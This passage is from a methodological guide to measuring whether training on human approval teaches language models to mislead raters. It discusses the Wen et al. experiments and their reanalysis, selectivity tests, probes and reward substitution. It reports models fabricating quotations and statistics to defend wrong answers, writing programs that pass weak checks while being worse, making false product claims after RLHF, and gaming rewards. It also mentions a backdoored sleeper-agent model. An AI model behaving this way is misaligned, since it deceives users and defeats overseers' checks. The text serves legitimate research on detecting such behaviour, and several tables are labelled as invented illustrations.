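These experiments are only worth running if they are large enough. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as expected. For two groups with approval rates p₁ and p₂ that differ by d, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is:

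n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The constant 7.85 comes from 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference between 45% and 55% approval, each group needs 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 judgments. If the question concerns only wrong answers and 70% of the answers are wrong, raters have to judge about 560 answers in each group to provide 390 judgments of wrong answers.

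Detecting a difference between two effects takes more judgments than detecting a single effect of the same size. In the style exchange, the new style raised approval by 8 points for the old claims and 18 for the new ones, so the two effects differ by 10 points. Detecting that difference takes about 785 judgments for each of the four combinations of style and claims, or 3,140 in total, because four approval rates contribute random error instead of two. Detecting an average style effect of 10 points takes only about 785 judgments in total, the same as a simple comparison of two groups. An investigator with a small budget can therefore estimate the average effects but should not expect to learn whether style and claims reinforce each other.

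These figures assume that every judgment comes from a different person. In practice, each rater judges many answers, and a lenient rater is lenient throughout, so 20 judgments from one person contain less information than 20 from different people. The required number has to be multiplied by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater, and ρ measures how similar the same rater's judgments are to one another. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgments by different raters, and 1 if they are identical. If each rater judges 20 answers and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

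| Aim | Independent judgments | With 20 judgments per rater | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point difference between two groups | 390 per group | 760 per group | 38 per group |
| Detect a 10-point difference between two differences | 785 per cell | 1,530 per cell | 77 per cell |

The full factor applies when each rater belongs to only one group, as in a test of a tool or a lesson. It overstates the number needed in a matched-rewrite study, where each rater judges some originals and some rewrites, because a lenient rater raises approval of both about equally. The factor makes little difference when each rater gives only two judgments. Bo and colleagues planned for about 200 answers in each condition of each task, two from each of 100 people, and a ρ of 0.05 would have raised that to only 210.

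The number of available experts usually limits these tests. To show that a tool reduces non-experts' approval of wrong answers by 10 points more than experts', an investigator needs the numbers in the bottom row for each group, with and without the tool, which means more than 150 experts making 20 judgments each. If that many aren't available, it is better to test the tool on non-experts alone and have the experts check the rewrites.

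More raters can't make up for too few answers. A thousand people judging the same six answers would give a precise estimate for those six, but another six might give a different result. The sample should include as many different answers as the experts have time to check.

### What each cause predicts

As before, the "lead" in the table is how much more approval the new model's answers get than the old model's. Lenient raters alone can't create a lead, because the same people judge both models, but they can raise approval of both.

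| Design | Lenient raters | Liking for a surface feature | Clearer explanations | Persuasive arguments | Commonest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched rewrite that removes one feature | No change | Lead shrinks, usually for correct and wrong answers | Lead shrinks for correct answers, if the feature made them clearer | Lead remains for wrong answers | The rewrite also changes a claim |
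| Style exchange | No difference between the four versions | New style raises approval | Only correct answers gain approval | New claims raise approval of wrong answers | Subtler errors look like persuasive arguments |
| More time | Little change | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks for correct answers | Lead remains if raters can't check the evidence | Raters don't use the time |
| Sources or checking tools | Approval of wrong answers falls | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks for correct answers | Lead shrinks | Investigators credit the closed gap to one cause |
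| General warning | Approval of all answers falls | Lead mostly remains | Lead mostly remains | Lead mostly remains | Raters also reject correct answers |
| Training in the subject | Approval of wrong answers falls on the topics taught | Lead shrinks on the topics taught | Lead shrinks for correct answers on the topics taught | Lead shrinks on the topics taught | The lesson gives away the answers |

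## Testing whether training taught the model to persuade

Experiments on saved answers can show that a new model's arguments lead people to approve more of its wrong answers. To find out whether training on approval caused this, researchers have to compare models that differ only in that training.

### The main experiment

Wen and colleagues made this comparison with two small models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The reading model received the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, chose between them and argued for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem to check whether a program works.

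The researchers used three kinds of reward. For reading, one reward model predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and another predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. This rule stood in for human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Its results correlated with the raters' judgments at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

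People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned $1 to $9 per program, depending on whether they were right and how sure they were. Each setting covered 250 questions.

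| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved (FPR) | Verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed. It fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena setting, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards change a model's behavior.

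### Where the extra approvals went

We can work out from these figures how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Adding the approval rate to the share of mistaken verdicts counts each approved wrong answer twice, which gives:

change in wrong answers approved = ½ (change in approval + change in mistakes − change in correctness)

Each quantity here is a share of all answers. In the Chatbot Arena setting, the result is ½ (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8), or 9.3 points, so approved wrong answers account for almost the entire 9.4-point rise. If correctness stayed the same in the other two settings, approved wrong answers rose by about 14 points in programming, which was the whole increase there, and by 10.8 points in the other reading setting, where approvals of correct answers fell by 4.8 points.

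If raters favored longer or more polished answers, their approval of correct answers should have risen too, so the model learning to write that way explains these results poorly. The raters' leniency can't explain them either, because the same pool of people judged both models' answers.

Leftover errors are also an unlikely explanation for the reading results, because the FPR covers only questions that both models got wrong. Each reading question had two options, so both models chose the same wrong one and only their arguments differed. The programming comparison is less strict, because two programs can fail the same problem for different reasons, and one bug may be harder to find than the other.

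Carelessness does not explain the result, because the raters used the full three minutes for both models' reading answers, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate also rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

The experiment also included models trained directly on correctness, which raters judged on 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and the FPR rose much less than it did after training on the approval-like rewards. However, their arguments on the reading task were generally unconvincing, and raters often answered that they were unsure. The reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so training did not encourage the model to explain its answer well. Raters may therefore have approved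 fewer wrong answers partly because the explanations were poor for right and wrong answers alike.

Wen and colleagues hired people with relevant experience and dropped some after a trial, including those who agreed blindly with the model. They did not vary the raters' expertise, so the study shows the approval gap growing within one group but does not measure the expertise difference, D. Less careful raters might have approved even more wrong answers, and specialists might have approved fewer.

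### What the reanalysis changed

In their 2026 reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues traced the missing information to a setting that cut each story to 482 tokens during training. The estimate that this made some 86–88% of examples unanswerable came from GPT-4o's comparison of the full and shortened stories. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

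Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern in the Chatbot Arena setting: reward rose while accuracy fell. Their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always answers B has to argue for B whether or not it is correct.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. In this run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories short again, and accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered.

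That second run also complicates their explanation. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition it disappeared even with the stories cut. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have made some difference, but the researchers did not test them separately. However, this definition misses cases where training makes arguments more convincing while accuracy stays flat, and nobody showed the new models' arguments to human raters. Even in the fully repaired run, people might have approved a larger share of the remaining wrong answers.

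According to the reanalysis, Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design, because real raters with little time can't check long texts. Wen also pointed to the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, whose judges could not read the stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as verified quotations and debate between models. They also pointed out that the original paper never mentions the cuts and describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

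Some real raters will be unable to check what they reward, and this experiment models that situation reasonably well. But a developer who trains a model on reading comprehension will usually let the model read the text. The human ratings are still evidence that this training produced arguments that misled people who had the passage in front of them, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so or how large the effect would be.

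The programming result depends less on the missing text. The code cut about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the effect of these limits is unknown.

### Sorting the reported behaviors

Fabricated evidence is the clearest case of learned persuasion among the behaviors that Wen and colleagues describe. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The starting model also fabricated evidence, but raters sometimes found it nonsensical or irrelevant. The fabrications are more than a surface habit, because training made them more convincing and removing them would change the answer's claims.

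**Consistent argument** is harder to classify. The starting model sometimes defended option A and then drifted into defending B, which made its mistakes easier to spot. The trained model defended one option throughout. This makes wrong answers more persuasive, but it would also make correct answers clearer. It could also be a by-product of always choosing the same letter. To classify it, we would need to know how training changed the model's arguments for correct answers.

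Less readable code is weak evidence of learned persuasion, because the reward came from running two tests, not from a reader whom tangled code could confuse. The tangled code may have been a by-product of the length limit or of finding quick ways to pass the tests. It still misled people, because they had to rely on simple tests of their own.

The training reward made a difference on those simple tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but contained an error that raters easily found. The trained model had learned to satisfy a weak check that raters happened to use too. In this example, training made the program worse and its failure harder to see, so the result can't be explained only by the model fixing the obvious bugs first.

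These behaviors would be evidence of strategic persuasion only if the model used them more on wrong answers than on correct ones. The qualitative analysis doesn't show this, because it mostly describes wrong answers.

### Comparing sources of reward

A stronger experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions, changing only the source of the reward. One copy would learn from non-experts' ratings, another from experts' ratings and another from verified correctness. New groups of non-experts and experts would then judge answers from all the copies. The table shows invented results for the non-experts.

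| Reward used in training | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80% | 40% |
| Non-experts' ratings | 85% | 62% |
| Experts' ratings | 85% | 48% |
| Verified correctness | 78% | 42% |

Training on experts' ratings raised approval of both correct and wrong answers by about 0.2 on the scale used for d′, as we would expect if both groups of raters liked the same surface feature. Training on non-experts' ratings raised approval of wrong answers by a further 14 points. The likely cause is something experts would have marked down, such as an invented study.

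The expert-trained model is a better comparison than the model trained only on correctness, because experts also reward clear explanations. A model trained only on correctness could explain its answers poorly, which could lower approval, as seems to have happened in the reading experiment.

For a fair comparison, each reward should be based on a similar number of ratings, and training should move each model about equally far from its starting point. Otherwise the non-expert version might look more persuasive just because it trained longer. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times, because two runs with the same reward can produce different models, and adding raters won't correct for an unusual run. Correctness will probably improve by different amounts across the models, so researchers should again compare wrong answers on questions that all the models got wrong.

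Researchers can also vary when people rate answers. *RLHS* (2025) compares ordinary RLHF with training on hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing a simulated outcome of the advice. RLHF produced higher immediate satisfaction, but hindsight training produced better ratings in hindsight and served users' real interests better. For the advice about boiling water, raters would give their rating after seeing the result of a nitrate test. They would not need more expertise, so the comparison isolates the effect of the information they have when they rate.

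A version of this test that takes less compute requires no retraining. Researchers sample many answers to each question from the starting model, select the answer each reward scores highest, and show the selected answers to new raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used this method, called best-of-N sampling, to compare a real preference model with an ideal one that always preferred the truthful answer. The method shows which answers a reward scores highest among those the starting model can already write. It would miss a tactic that the model would discover only through long training, so finding no effect is weak evidence that full training would be safe.

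### Following the model through training

Comparing the model only before and after training doesn't show the order in which its behavior changed. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In this invented example, half the answers are correct at every checkpoint.

| Stage of training | Average length | Wrong answers with invented evidence | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
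|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 words | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| One third | 320 words | 20% | 85% | 48% |
| Two thirds | 320 words | 35% | 85% | 55% |
| End | 320 words | 50% | 85% | 62% |

In the first third of training, answers grow longer and approval rises for both correct and wrong ones, which suggests a learned surface habit. Length then stops growing, but approval of wrong answers keeps rising along with the amount of invented evidence, so length alone can't explain the later rise. Invented evidence might explain it, but something else could have changed at the same time. A style exchange between two checkpoints could test that.

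Measuring the model at checkpoints during training would also test the claim in *The Policy Cliff* that the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment leapt to a persuasive style that suits the flawed reward. Measurements from only before and after training can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The difference matters to developers because regular checks can catch a gradual change early but may miss a sudden one that happens between checks.

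Raters should judge answers from all the checkpoints in mixed order, because practice and fatigue may have distorted the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues. The raters should also be people whose judgments did not train the reward model. If the reward rises but new raters' approval doesn't, the model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which may not help it persuade people. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the people who judged the final answers had not supplied the judgments used in training.

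### The selectivity test

To test whether a model persuades selectively, researchers choose a feature that makes answers more persuasive, such as citing an invented study, and measure how much training increased it among wrong and right answers:

S = (W₁ − W₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

W is the share of wrong answers with the feature, R is the share of right answers with it, and 0 and 1 mean before and after training.

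| Case | Wrong answers | Right answers | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training spread the feature evenly | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 30 − 30 = 0 points |
| Training concentrated it on wrong answers | 20% → 50% | 20% → 25% | 30 − 5 = 25 points |

Someone who looked only at wrong answers would see the same 30-point rise in both cases.

The comparison should be made within each question, because a model may write differently about different subjects. Suppose half the questions concern drug doses, where 20% of answers are right, and half concern geography, where 80% are right. Before training, the model invents a study in 20% of its answers on each subject, whether right or wrong. After training, it does so in 50% of its answers about doses, whether right or wrong, and still in 20% of those about geography. When the two subjects are pooled, the share of answers with an invented study rises from 20%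 to 44% among wrong answers and from 20% to 26% among right ones, so S appears to be 18 points even though it is zero within each subject.

Researchers can avoid this error by sampling, say, 40 answers to each question from each version of the model. They then calculate S for each question to which both versions gave some right and some wrong answers, and average the results. This leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, where persuasion could do the most damage. Like any difference between two differences, S needs a large sample, although counting features costs less than collecting ratings.

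The test should count features, because approval can rise more for wrong answers even if the features increase equally in correct and wrong answers. A well-argued case may make little difference to a correct answer that readers would have approved anyway, but win approval for a wrong one that they would have rejected. So although the extra approvals in the reading experiment went to wrong answers, that alone doesn't show that the model argued differently when it was wrong.

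### A feature that starts at different levels

Data in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) show how misleading S can be if the feature was much more common in one group to begin with. Small Llama models acted as shop assistants, before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. A user wanted a particular product feature, such as 5G. The assistant was privately told that the cheapest product had this feature, told that it lacked it, or not told either way. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature. The last column shows the actual increase as a share of the possible increase.

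| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 10.3 points | 82% |
| Information missing | 20.9% | 84.5% | 63.6 points | 80% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 56.1 points | 64% |

The top row could have risen by at most 12.5 points, so the S of about 46 points from comparing the bottom row with the top one is weaker evidence of selectivity than it looks. As a share of the possible rise, the effect was smaller for false claims than for true ones. An assistant that simply said "yes" about 80% of the time when it would previously have said something else would produce nearly the same first two rows. On the scale used for d′, however, false claims again rose more than true ones (1.65 against 0.86).

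The data therefore don't show whether the model favored false claims, but they do show a large increase in false claims, which is what harms the user. To avoid this ambiguity, investigators should choose features that were about equally common in right and wrong answers before training, as in the two cases above.

### What a positive or zero result means

A positive S can arise without any planning. Suppose training teaches a model to cite a study more often, whatever its answer. A real study usually exists to support a correct answer but not a wrong one, so when the answer is wrong, the model usually produces a false citation.

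| | Wrong answers | Right answers | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any study cited | 40% → 75% | 40% → 75% | 0 points |
| Real study cited | 20% → 25% | 20% → 50% | −25 points |
| Invented study cited | 20% → 50% | 20% → 25% | 25 points |

The model habitually cites studies in every answer, and it invents more of them when fewer real ones are available. Counting all citations as well as invented ones would show this.

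Ordinary reinforcement can also produce selectivity. Suppose an invented study raises approval of wrong answers from 40% to 60% but approval of right ones only from 85% to 87%. Inventing a study then adds ten times as much reward on wrong answers as on right ones. If the model's internal activity differs when it is unsure, training can link inventing studies to that difference. The model doesn't have to reason about what a rater will believe. Williams and colleagues found models targeting gullible users, but that doesn't by itself prove planning either.

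A positive S for a feature that persuades people is therefore evidence of the selective pattern, but not of intent as Carroll and colleagues use the term. The pattern may matter more than the intent to someone deciding whether to trust the answers.

An S of zero doesn't rule out learned persuasion either, because a model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong can't save its best arguments for them. The model in the reading experiment probably couldn't tell, because it rarely had enough of the story during training to know the answer. It may have learned to invent quotations for whichever option it chose. S would then be zero because the persuasion wasn't strategic, but training would still have taught the model to persuade, and readers would still approve more wrong answers.

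How to interpret the result also depends on which feature increased. If right and wrong answers grew longer by the same amount, that suggests the model learned a surface habit. But a rise in invented evidence is learned persuasion even if it is equal in right and wrong answers.

Researchers could also give the model the same question twice, telling it once that the reader has the source text to check the answer against, and once that the reader doesn't. If training made the model invent more quotations only when the reader lacks the text, its behavior depends on how likely the reader is to catch them. Changing only what the model is told about the reader is more informative than comparing easy-to-check questions with hard-to-check ones, because questions that are hard to check are often harder to answer as well.

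### Reasoning traces and internal probes

A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer, may provide some evidence about planning. A trace that includes "I can't find a trial, but the reader won't look it up, so I'll describe one" would be much stronger evidence of planning than any value of S. Researchers could also delete that sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer no longer includes the invented trial, the deleted reasoning probably helped cause the invention.

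A reasoning trace that shows no intent to mislead is weaker evidence, because a model can invent a study without writing its reason in the trace. The trained reading model's answers begin with its choice, so there is no earlier reasoning to inspect. Training can also change the traces if the reward depends on their content. Reasoning before answering does not ensure honesty either. Liang and colleagues found that it increased empty rhetoric and misleading but literally true statements in several models, including GPT-4o-mini.

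Researchers can also try to measure what the model treats as true. Liang and colleagues turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and took the probability that the model gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated an index:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It is also 0 for a model that always states the opposite of what it believes, so researchers must check whether the correlation between claims and beliefs is positive or negative. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts but not much more confused about them.

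This measure could improve the selectivity test. Researchers would split wrong answers into those the model rates as probably wrong and those it rates as probably right. If invented evidence rises equally in both groups, the model's doubt isn't triggering it. If it rises mainly in the answers the model doubts, an innocent mistake is a poor explanation. The measure is still indirect, because the model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not reflect what guided it when it wrote the original answer.

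A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, so it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3% on that model, where 50% is chance. Even their improved version did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained themselves.

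The failure has at least two possible explanations. The trained model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, leaving the probe nothing to find, or the probe may have learned a pattern specific to the sleeper agent. Before treating a negative result as reassuring, researchers should show that the probe works on the model they are investigating, for example by testing whether it detects the model defending, when told to, answers the model has just identified as wrong. Even passing this test may not be enough, because deception on instruction can look different inside the model from misleading behavior that training produced unintentionally.

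### When penalizing one feature strengthens another

If developers retrain the model with a penalty on one feature and the approval gap persists, that feature may still have caused the original gap, because the model can make up for the lost reward in another way.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small Llama model. They subtracted four or eight points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and repeated each training run four times. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also expressed more confidence, and the model became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

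Suppose long answers account for four points of an approval gap. A developer retrains the model with a penalty on length. The model now writes short answers, but it also stops hedging, which adds three points to the gap. The gap falls by only one point, and the developer might wrongly conclude that this was all length had contributed. Matched rewrites of saved answers avoid this problem because the model can't adapt to them.

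Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can't tell a successful repair from a substitution by scoring the repaired reward on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer, because the substitution appears only in the new answers the retrained model writes. None of the 30 repair methods they surveyed was published with the evidence needed to rule out a substitution. They recommend applying the repaired reward to at least two starting models, through training or best-of-N sampling, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

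When the test concerns an approval gap, new raters should also judge the retrained model's answers, and the selectivity test should include features that the developer did not penalize. For example, a penalty on invented studies might lead a model to mislead with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shopping experiment, such statements did nearly twice as much harm to users' choices after RLHF as before, and a count of false claims would not have included them.
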